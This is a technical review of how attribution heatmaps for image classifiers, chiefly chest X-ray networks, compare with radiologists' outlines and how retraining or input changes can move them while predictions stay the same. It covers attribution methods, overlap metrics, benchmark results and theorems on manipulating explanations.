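# Robustness of explanation pipelines: how the heatmaps of image classifiers can be pushed toward or away from reference regions

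## Classifiers, heatmaps and reference regions

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as breeds of dog, types of road sign or diseases visible on an X-ray. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic controlled by millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large collection of labelled images. Nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular image received a particular label. Attribution methods try to explain a trained network's prediction for one image by giving each pixel a score for its part in that prediction. The scores, laid over the image as colours, form a heatmap, or saliency map.

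People use heatmaps to check whether a network bases its predictions on sensible parts of the image. They usually compare the heatmap with a reference mask, the region that a human expert such as a radiologist has marked as relevant. The heatmap depends on both the network and the attribution method, so it makes sense to evaluate the two together as an explanation pipeline. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that retraining the network or altering the image can move the heatmap onto or off the expert's region, often with little change in accuracy.

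### What the network computes

For an image $x$ the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Heatmaps usually start from the raw scores rather than the probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores to synthesise images typical of one class, because the probability of "dog" can rise when the score for "cat" falls, even if the raw score for "dog" stays the same.

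One patient can have several findings at once, so a network trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, gives a separate output for each of 14 findings. Each output has its own heatmap. A heatmap therefore depends on the network, the image, the class and the explanation method.

### Five attribution methods

The simplest method, vanilla gradient, comes from the same work by Simonyan and colleagues. It asks how much the class score would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount:

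$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The idea comes from linear models. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value across the three colour channels. The method is very fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

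Its weakness is that it describes the network only at the image itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so vanilla gradient gives no credit to the only input there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the image $x$:

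$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output for the class. Each pixel's score measures how much its own change contributed to that output as the image faded in from black. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

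The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that when a method multiplies by pixel values and zero encodes black, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

Smilkov and colleagues were mainly interested in a different defect. Raw gradient heatmaps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. They found that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, and proposed to average it over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

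$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad replaces the slope at one point with the typical slope nearby. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. But the clearer pictures may not be more accurate, because Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels might correctly describe what the network does, in which case smoothing removes information. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the averaging also adds an error, because some of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. These leave noise in almost every SmoothGrad heatmap, at a proportion of up to about 12.6 per cent.

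Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, does not differentiate the score. It hands the score back through the network layer by layer, like a sum of money that each neuron divides among the neurons that fed it. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, give the common ε-rule as

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

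Here $r_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ passes back, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to the input of neuron $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. Apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how the network is built, so two networks with identical outputs for every image can still receive different heatmaps. Vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients do not have this flaw, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

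Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly it responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weight each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it ($Z$ is the number of cells in the grid):

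$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result highlights the places where filters that favour the class responded strongly. The ReLU drops places that count against the class, which often belong to another object. Without it, the heatmaps located objects less well. For VGG, a standard network of the time, the heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. This enlargement is largely why published Grad-CAM pictures show smooth blobs. Because the method is specific to convolutional networks, Baniecki and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, which also included vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

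These methods can disagree about the same prediction even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a small example that compares Integrated Gradients with Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ended at 1, while Shapley-Shubik splits it equally. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. They argue, however, that their axioms single out Integrated Gradients among methods that follow one path from baseline to image. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide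 four sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but they can't settle which notion of importance a radiologist has in mind.

### Matching the expert and matching the network

A heatmap can be right in two senses. In this report, it is aligned if it overlaps with the expert's mask, and faithful if it shows what the network uses, whether or not an expert would approve.

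Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner that prints a small label in the corner of each image. A network trained on the hospital's archive can then predict disease fairly well from the label alone. An attribution method that highlights the label is entirely faithful to this network, but its heatmap misses the radiologist's mask completely. The poor overlap results from a flaw in the network, which the heatmap helps the user detect. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recounts a similar case from a study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which a classifier recognised horses in photographs by the watermark of a horse photographer.

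Now suppose the same network comes with a heatmap over the diseased part of the lung. The heatmap aligns perfectly with the reference region but misrepresents what the network relied on. This is the worse outcome, because a radiologist who sees the expected region highlighted has no reason to look further.

A heatmap may not fully match the mask even when the network and the attribution method are both sound, because useful evidence can lie outside the object. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf underneath. They considered scoring methods by the share of attribution inside human-drawn boxes but decided against it, because no empirical test they could think of, including this one, could distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method.

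Baniecki and colleagues take that argument further, saying that overlap with a mask evaluates the whole pipeline, and mostly the network in it. They quote Samek and colleagues (2016), who wrote that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view". The masks that much of the literature nevertheless calls "ground truth" are ground truth only about where the disease is. There is no comparable record of what the network uses, which is partly why researchers fall back on masks. One substitute is to scramble the highest-scored pixels and measure how far the class score drops, but the score may drop only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data.

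### Four measures of overlap

Let $E_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ and let the mask $M$ contain $k$ pixels. Baniecki and colleagues rely mainly on two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Rank accuracy is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that lie inside the mask. Two further measures are common in medical studies. The hit rate is the share of images in which the single highest-scored pixel lies inside the mask; Selvaraju and colleagues describe it under the name "pointing game", a test by Zhang and colleagues. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the heatmap into a region $H$ by keeping only the pixels above some threshold, and then divides the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together:

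$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

Suppose an image has 16 pixels, 4 of them inside the mask. The scores inside the mask are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Outside, one pixel scores 0.7 and the other eleven score 0.3 each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 6 inside, 4 outside: 6 / 10 | 0.6 |
| Rank accuracy | Top four pixels are 3, 2, 1 and 0.7; three lie inside | 0.75 |
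| Hit | Top pixel (3) lies inside | yes |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 3 shared pixels, 5 covered together | 0.6 |

A uniform heatmap, with the same score everywhere, has a mass accuracy of 4/16 = 0.25, which is the mask's share of the image. This is the baseline that other heatmaps should exceed. If the mask covered 60 per cent of the image, the baseline would be 0.6, so a mass accuracy is hard to interpret without the size of the mask.

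The measures are also sensitive to different properties of the heatmap. If the top score in the example were 300 instead of 3, mass accuracy would rise to 0.99, while rank accuracy would stay at 0.75. In the original example, mass accuracy is 0.4 below its maximum, mostly because of eleven faint pixels that a reader would hardly notice on the screen. IoU depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, the thresholded region includes all twelve outside pixels and IoU falls to 0.19. The hit rate depends on only one pixel per image.

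Mass accuracy only makes sense for non-negative scores, and some methods produce negative ones, so Baniecki and colleagues rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling can change mass accuracy. It doesn't in the example, because the lowest score is already 0, but if every pixel had scored one point more, mass accuracy would be 0.38 before rescaling and 0.6 after it. On real X-rays, mass and rank accuracy do mostly rise and fall together. Baniecki and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 in networks they had retrained toward the masks and 0.87 in networks they had retrained away from them. A pipeline's best-worst gap is the difference in alignment between two such versions of it.

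### Who can move a heatmap

Noppel sorts manipulations by whether someone interferes with the input image, the training data, the network, or the whole system around it. For image classifiers, the main division is between people who control the weights and people who control only an image.

The developer or supplier controls the weights and can retrain the network so that its heatmaps change while its accuracy stays about the same. This retraining, known here as weight manipulation, can affect every image the network processes. An outsider who submits an image, or intercepts it on its way to the network, can instead make a small change to the pixels, called an input perturbation. This affects one image at a time and leaves the weights as an auditor last examined them. A backdoor attack can combine the two kinds of access. The supplier trains the network to respond to a trigger, such as a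 sticker, and anyone who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor later.

Someone who runs the whole system has even more power, because they can replace the heatmap with any image. Poisoning the training data seems so far to give an attacker little control over heatmaps. Noppel describes a student project that produced false heatmaps in some settings by changing only the data. The attack had to alter every training batch, and using a different graphics card made it fail.

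Attackers' aims also vary. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe ten common attacks by what the attacker changes and whether the prediction and the explanation stay similar afterwards. Noppel reduces the aims to a few types.

| Prediction | Heatmap | Noppel's term | What it could look like on an X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
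| stays | changes | prediction-preserving | The network still predicts disease from the scanner label, but the heatmap now covers the lung |
| changes | stays | explanation-preserving | The network misses the disease, and the heatmap looks the same as before |
| changes | changes | dual | The network misses the disease, and the heatmap points to a harmless spot |
| does not matter | changes | explanation-only | The heatmap becomes useless, whatever the diagnosis |

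An attacker who changes heatmaps may want the same heatmap for all images, any heatmap sufficiently different from the original, or a target heatmap that depends on the image. Retraining toward expert masks has the third kind of goal, because every image has its own mask.

Noppel distinguishes a manipulated network that is about as accurate as the original from one that agrees with it image by image. Two networks that each classify 90 of 100 images correctly can disagree on as many as 20 of them. Little change in accuracy is enough for a supplier who has to pass an acceptance test, but someone who secretly replaces a network already in use also needs to match its individual predictions, or users may notice.

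Research has covered these routes unevenly. Of the 25 studies in the survey's list of attacks, nine alter only the input to a fixed model, six change only the model, and three change model and data together. Most attacks require enough access to the network to compute its gradients, though a few search for a suitable perturbation by trial and error. The best-known defence against altered images, adversarial training, trains a network on images perturbed to fool it. It offers no protection against the model's supplier, who controls the training. Of the 11 studies on image classification that Baniecki and Biecek count, 8 use ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so there is much less evidence about X-rays.

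Access to a network also doesn't show what someone intends to do with it. A developer who discovers that a network relies on scanner labels may retrain it so that its heatmaps match the radiologists' masks, hoping to fix the problem. Noppel warns that this kind of guidance has much in common with deliberate manipulation and can turn into it by accident, since the heatmaps move onto the lung but the network may still use the label.

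## Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Heatmaps often miss the region an expert marks, even when nobody has tampered with the network or the image. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined the disease. Researchers largely agree that the heatmaps of ordinary classifiers match these outlines less well than a second radiologist's outlines do. They disagree about whether the attribution methods or the networks cause the mismatch.

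### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, on several convolutional networks. They published the radiologists' outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset, which covers ten findings on 902 CheXpert images of 700 patients. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), a later chest X-ray study, two board-certified radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the outlines. The radiologists outlined only the findings that the CheXpert labels marked as present.

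Three other radiologists outlined the findings in the test images and marked the most representative point of each. Comparing their outlines (by IoU) and points (by hit rate) with the reference masks shows how well a human expert does on the same task.

All seven methods did significantly worse than these radiologists. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It located findings better when the network was more confident in its prediction.

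Radiologists' outlines themselves fall well short of perfect agreement. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) compared the two groups' outlines and found that the second group drew tighter ones, typically covering 68 per cent of the area of the reference mask, although both groups had the same instructions. The IoU for such a pair cannot exceed 0.68, even if the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one. Part of any heatmap's shortfall therefore comes from how generously a particular radiologist draws the outline.

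Arun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they applied eight attribution methods to several convolutional networks, using X-rays of pneumonia and of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before doctors rely on them. They also compared the heatmaps with the output of segmentation networks, which learn from masks to outline the disease. This comparison is demanding because a classifier learns only whether the disease is present, so one would expect a gap even if the heatmaps were perfectly faithful.

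### Position and size

A heatmap can score well just because the disease is usually in the same place. In a single-author preprint, Qiu measured this effect. He drew a box around the largest bright area of each heatmap and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with the radiologist's box. Then he shifted the same box, placed it at random or centred it in the image, and counted again. If the moved box does as well, the original score doesn't show whether the heatmap found the disease.

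On ChestX-ray14, another large collection of chest X-rays, a box at a fixed position counted as locating an enlarged heart every time under the more lenient of Qiu's two overlap measures. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping, reliably beat the moved boxes on only two or three of eight to ten findings. Radiologists beat the boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison. His test is conservative, so the true counts may be higher for both the heatmaps and the radiologists. Still, it shows that the task is feasible and that a respectable average can hide many findings on which the heatmap does not reliably beat a moved box.

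Size has the opposite effect and can make a good heatmap look bad. At the usual threshold on ChestX-ray14, the box from class activation mapping typically covered 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, and the box from Grad-CAM 2.8 times. At those sizes, the IoU can't exceed 0.17 (1/5.9) for class activation mapping or 0.36 for Grad-CAM, however well centred the box is. The hit rate avoids this problem. These networks' last feature maps are 7 by 7 grids, so each cell covers about 2 per cent of the image, which probably explains part of the trouble with small findings in the study by Saporta and colleagues.

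### Transformers and language models

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer type of network. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The two networks performed about equally well on images from the same hospital, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837. Chapagai and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM hit rates on those images and on images from Stanford (CheXpert) and Hanoi (VinDr-CXR).

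| Images | Annotated findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, findings with a human benchmark | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| CheXpert, all | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| VinDr-CXR | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

The reference masks in CheXlocalize typically cover about a fifth of the image, so a random point would land inside one roughly 20 per cent of the time. Both networks do better than that on CheXpert, but neither comes close to the radiologists. Hit rates also vary widely between findings. DenseNet-121 hit an enlarged heart 96 per cent of the time on the NIH images and a thickened pleura, the membrane around the lung, 5 per cent of the time on the Hanoi images.

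The transformer's lower scores may reflect a problem with Grad-CAM rather than with the regions the transformer relies on. Chapagai and colleagues also ran two methods that work on any network. LIME blanks out patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output, and SHAP estimates each pixel's average contribution using Shapley values from game theory. On the transformer, LIME's and SHAP's measures of how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM's correlated poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). This suggests that Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, is poorly suited to this transformer.

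Researchers have begun to test multimodal language models, which handle both images and text, on the same data. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the CheXlocalize hit rate to compare these models with radiologists and with a convolutional network explained by Grad-CAM. However, the location a language model gives when asked is another prediction, and it may have little to do with how the model reached its diagnosis. Attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each part of an image, are closer to the heatmaps discussed here, but they can also mislead. Qiu describes a study that covered patches of medical images and recorded how much the outputs of vision-language models changed. In six of seven tests, covering the patches that stood out in the attention map tended to change the output less.

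### Is the method or the network at fault?

Saporta and colleagues conclude that researchers must address important limitations of attribution methods before anyone relies on these methods in medical imaging. Baniecki and colleagues reply that the low scores may mainly reflect how badly the networks locate disease.

Baniecki and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, following the setup of Saporta and colleagues, and explained it with Grad-CAM. Before they retrained the model toward or away from the masks, the heatmaps' hit rate was only 0.11 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 0.36 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), although the model's AUROCs for these findings were 0.84 and 0.83. They acknowledge that their baseline scores differ from the published ones and attribute this to possible differences in training and in computing the heatmaps.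 If such details matter, a hit rate describes a particular pipeline rather than Grad-CAM in general.

There is good evidence that some methods are at fault in some cases. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain heatmaps barely changed after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. Such heatmaps can't accurately describe what the network learned. Chapagai and colleagues' own Grad-CAM heatmaps changed completely under this test for both networks, which rules out that basic failure but doesn't establish that the heatmaps are faithful.

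For DenseNet-121, one can say more. The network computes a class score by averaging each feature map over the grid, multiplying the averages by learned weights and adding a constant $b_c$. Class activation mapping leaves out the averaging, so it gives a value $M_c(u,v)$ for each cell of the grid. With $H \times W$ cells and class score $z_c$,

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The map therefore divides the score exactly among the cells, and Grad-CAM shows its positive part. If the bright cells lie outside the outline, so does the positive evidence in the last layer. This favours Baniecki and colleagues, but not conclusively, because each cell in the last layer combines information from a much larger part of the image, so a bright cell over the heart can partly reflect something in the lung.

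### Identical architectures with different heatmaps

Baniecki and colleagues cite *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) in support. Watson and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their medical experiment used DenseNet-121 and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs). The networks were all around 76 per cent accurate.

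To compare the heatmaps of two networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which network a heatmap came from. If its accuracy is $M$, they define

$$S = 2\,|M - 0.5|, \qquad C = 1 - \text{average of } S \text{ over all pairs of networks}$$

A consistency $C$ of 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means that it always identifies the right network. SHAP heatmaps had a consistency of 0.33, which means the classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time. The heatmaps differed both in the lungs and heart and in the background.

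Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency of the explanations to the networks. Standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the inner layers of differently seeded networks differed greatly, while support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier, reached a consistency of 0.94.

This is good evidence that a single trained network is a poor basis for judging an attribution method, but weaker evidence that the methods aren't at fault. The choice of method mattered too, because when only the seed changed, consistency on the X-ray networks was 0.20 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for SHAP. The measure also picks up any systematic difference between two sets of heatmaps, even one too faint for a radiologist to notice. Watson and colleagues used no expert masks, so their results can't show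 whether any of the networks relied on the right part of the image.

### Features that radiologists do not use

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and measured how the diagnoses changed, instead of using attribution methods. Ten radiologists read 720 examinations at randomly chosen levels of blur, while five networks classified every examination at all nine levels. Radiologists also marked as many as three suspicious regions per image, and the researchers blurred only the inside or only the outside of these regions to see how the networks responded.

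For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, blurring made both radiologists and networks worse. But the networks used different fine detail, some of it outside the regions that the radiologists found most suspicious. Makino and colleagues leave open whether this detail is spurious or a sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made only the networks worse. After networks were trained on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced their ability to separate malignant from other soft tissue cases, so they had not needed the lost detail.

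This supports the central premise of Baniecki and colleagues because it shows, without using heatmaps, that medical classifiers can use evidence outside the region an expert outlined. It can't show how often they do so on chest X-rays, or how much this explains the gap that Saporta and colleagues found.

### Why overlap scores cannot settle the dispute

Saporta and colleagues held the network fixed and tried several explanation methods, which helps separate the method from the rest of the pipeline. But this only shows which method's heatmaps overlap most with the mask. If the network uses something outside the mask, the method with the most overlap may be the least faithful.

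Comparing networks with the same method doesn't solve the problem either, because a method can work better on one architecture than on another, as Grad-CAM did in the experiments by Chapagai and colleagues. Some studies change both the method and the network. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps of a convolutional network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The study reports better results for the attention maps of its own transformer, but this comparison doesn't show whether the transformer relies on better regions or attention maps describe a network better than Grad-CAM does.

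Qiu's experiments show most clearly that a map can overlap more with radiologists' outlines while being less faithful to the classifier. He made a map that marks unusual patches by comparing each X-ray with 1,000 others. It doesn't use the classifier, so it can't explain it, but on ChestX-ray14 it located 50 per cent of findings, averaged over the eight types and with a lenient overlap threshold. That is about as many as two standard explanations, class activation mapping (48 per cent) and Grad-CAM (53 per cent). Multiplying Qiu's map by the class activation map raised the figure to 60 per cent. But when he covered parts of the image to see what the classifier depended on, the combined map was the least faithful of the three he tested. The gain in overlap may also be overstated, because he developed the combined map on the same boxes he used to score it, and its lead was smaller on CheXlocalize.

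### Using heatmaps to catch errors

A hospital could use heatmaps without settling this dispute if implausible heatmaps reliably accompanied wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on findings that their networks reported as present, 47 to 66 per cent of which were false alarms. For each heatmap, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a uniform heatmap scores 1.

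For DenseNet-121, the typical score was about 1.6 for both correct and false alarms. The measure's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.48 on the NIH images and 0.49 on CheXpert, which is no better than guessing. It reached 0.62 on the Hanoi images, compared with 0.69 for the network's own confidence. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the original hospital did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site, and it made the DenseNet-121 detector worse in Hanoi.

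The measure only tests whether the attribution lies in the chest, so it can't detect a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the lung. A more precise check might catch more errors, but it would require the disease's location, and for a new patient there is no radiologist's outline to compare with.

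## Theoretical results on heatmaps that change while predictions stay the same

Watson and colleagues' X-ray networks were about equally accurate but had different heatmaps. This can happen because accuracy depends only on a network's outputs for real images, while many attribution methods depend on how the output would change if the pixels changed slightly, often into an image that no scanner would produce.

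### Two toy networks

Suppose images have only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second pixel is black (zero) in every real image. Compare the networks

$$f = 2x_1, \qquad g = 2x_1 + 50x_2$$

$f$ and $g$ give the same output for every real image, so no test on real images can distinguish them. But the gradient of $f$ is (2, 0) and the gradient of $g$ is (2, 50), so the vanilla gradient heatmap highlights only the first pixel for $f$ and mostly the second for $g$.

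Both gradients are correct. The output of $g$ would jump if the second pixel lit up, which could happen if the hospital bought a scanner that prints its label in that corner. But someone looking at the heatmap probably wants to know what produced the prediction for this image, and the second pixel contributed nothing to it. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value give the second pixel a score of zero in both networks, as does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

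Suppose a two-class classifier has the scores $S_1 = 2x_1$ and $S_2 = x_1$, and we add $50x_2$ to both. The factor $\exp(50x_2)$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the softmax, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same for all images, real or not, but the gradient of the first score changes from (2, 0) to (2, 50), and that of the second from (1, 0) to (1, 50).

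Explaining the difference between the scores solves this second problem, because the added term cancels and the gradient of $S_1 - S_2$ is (1, 0) in both versions. Explaining the probability also works. Neither remedy helps with $f$ and $g$. If each is the score of one class and the other class always scores 0, the score difference is $f$ or $g$ itself, with the same gradients as before. The gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times these, so the second pixel still dominates in $g$. The outputs of the two networks differ when $x_2$ is not zero, and the gradient reflects this whichever of these quantities one explains.

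### Equivalent networks with different heatmaps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the softmax problem in general form. Let $f_i$ be the score for class $i$ and add any function $q(x)$ to all the scores:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + q(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla q(x)$$

The probabilities and the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, do not change. Since $q$ is arbitrary, the gradient of any single score can take any form that a function's gradient can have. The argument holds for any data. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of one score may reveal nothing about how the network distinguishes the classes, although much of the field computes heatmaps from it.

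*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG19 network pretrained on ImageNet. After the alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from raw scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of its content. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

This manipulation works only if the scores share a softmax. Chest X-ray networks with a separate output for each finding usually convert each score into a probability separately, so adding something to a score changes its probability. These networks are therefore immune to this manipulation, but not to the one in the first toy example.

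Explaining probabilities has drawbacks beyond the one that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer raw scores. Srinivas and Fleuret note that when the network is very confident, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so small random effects of training can dominate the heatmap. They also show that the gradient of the loss can change a great deal while the loss hardly changes. As an example, they add a small, fast wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 100.

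Even a change in how pixel values are stored can change a heatmap. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and one that takes values from −1 to 0. A constant in the second network's first layer is adjusted so that both networks always make the same prediction. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.8 in the first network and −0.2 in the second. Gradient times input gives the pixel 2.4 in the first network and −0.6 in the second, while vanilla gradient gives it 3 in both. Integrated Gradients agrees across the two networks if the baseline is a black image, which means −1 in the second network, but not if every baseline pixel is 0 in both.

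### Directions in which real images never vary

The first toy example also has a general version, given in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). An image with $D$ pixel values is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, and almost all points in that space look like static. The paper makes the common assumption that real images lie on a surface with a much smaller number of dimensions, $d$, which is the number of independent ways to change a real image slightly and still have a real image. In the toy example, $D$ is 2 and $d$ is 1.

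Let $g$ be any classifier whose gradient is bounded and $h^t(x)$ any target heatmap, which may differ from image to image. Anders and colleagues prove that there is another classifier $\tilde g$ with exactly the same output as $g$ everywhere on the surface, and with a heatmap $h_{\tilde g}$ such that

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i - h^t(x)_i\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The left side is the mean squared difference between the new heatmap and the target, with both scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. In the proof, the classifiers agree on the surface, so their slopes along its $d$ directions must also agree, and each of these slopes may differ from the target by up to 1. The slopes in the other $D - d$ directions can be chosen to match the target, and Anders and colleagues show that a smooth function with the required slopes always exists. The squared errors therefore add up to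 at most $d$.

The MNIST images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so $D$ is 784. Anders and colleagues approximate the dataset's surface with 30 dimensions, which makes the bound about 0.04. A target with a score of 0.5 on 30 pixels and zero elsewhere differs from a blank heatmap by less than 0.01, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that a small false region would appear in the heatmap.

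The theorem covers vanilla gradient, gradient times input and the ε-rule of LRP. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the ε-rule is equivalent to computing a modified gradient, so the theorem extends to it. For gradient times input, Anders and colleagues must assume that the coordinates in the free directions are not zero. This excludes the toy network, but shifting the data easily satisfies the assumption. They have no general proof for Integrated Gradients, only a simple case and experiments.

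The simple case is a bank that decides on loans. Its classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 (with 1 for men and −1 for women) and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 0.5 on the bank's scale, gradient times input gives:

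| Classifier | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.95 |

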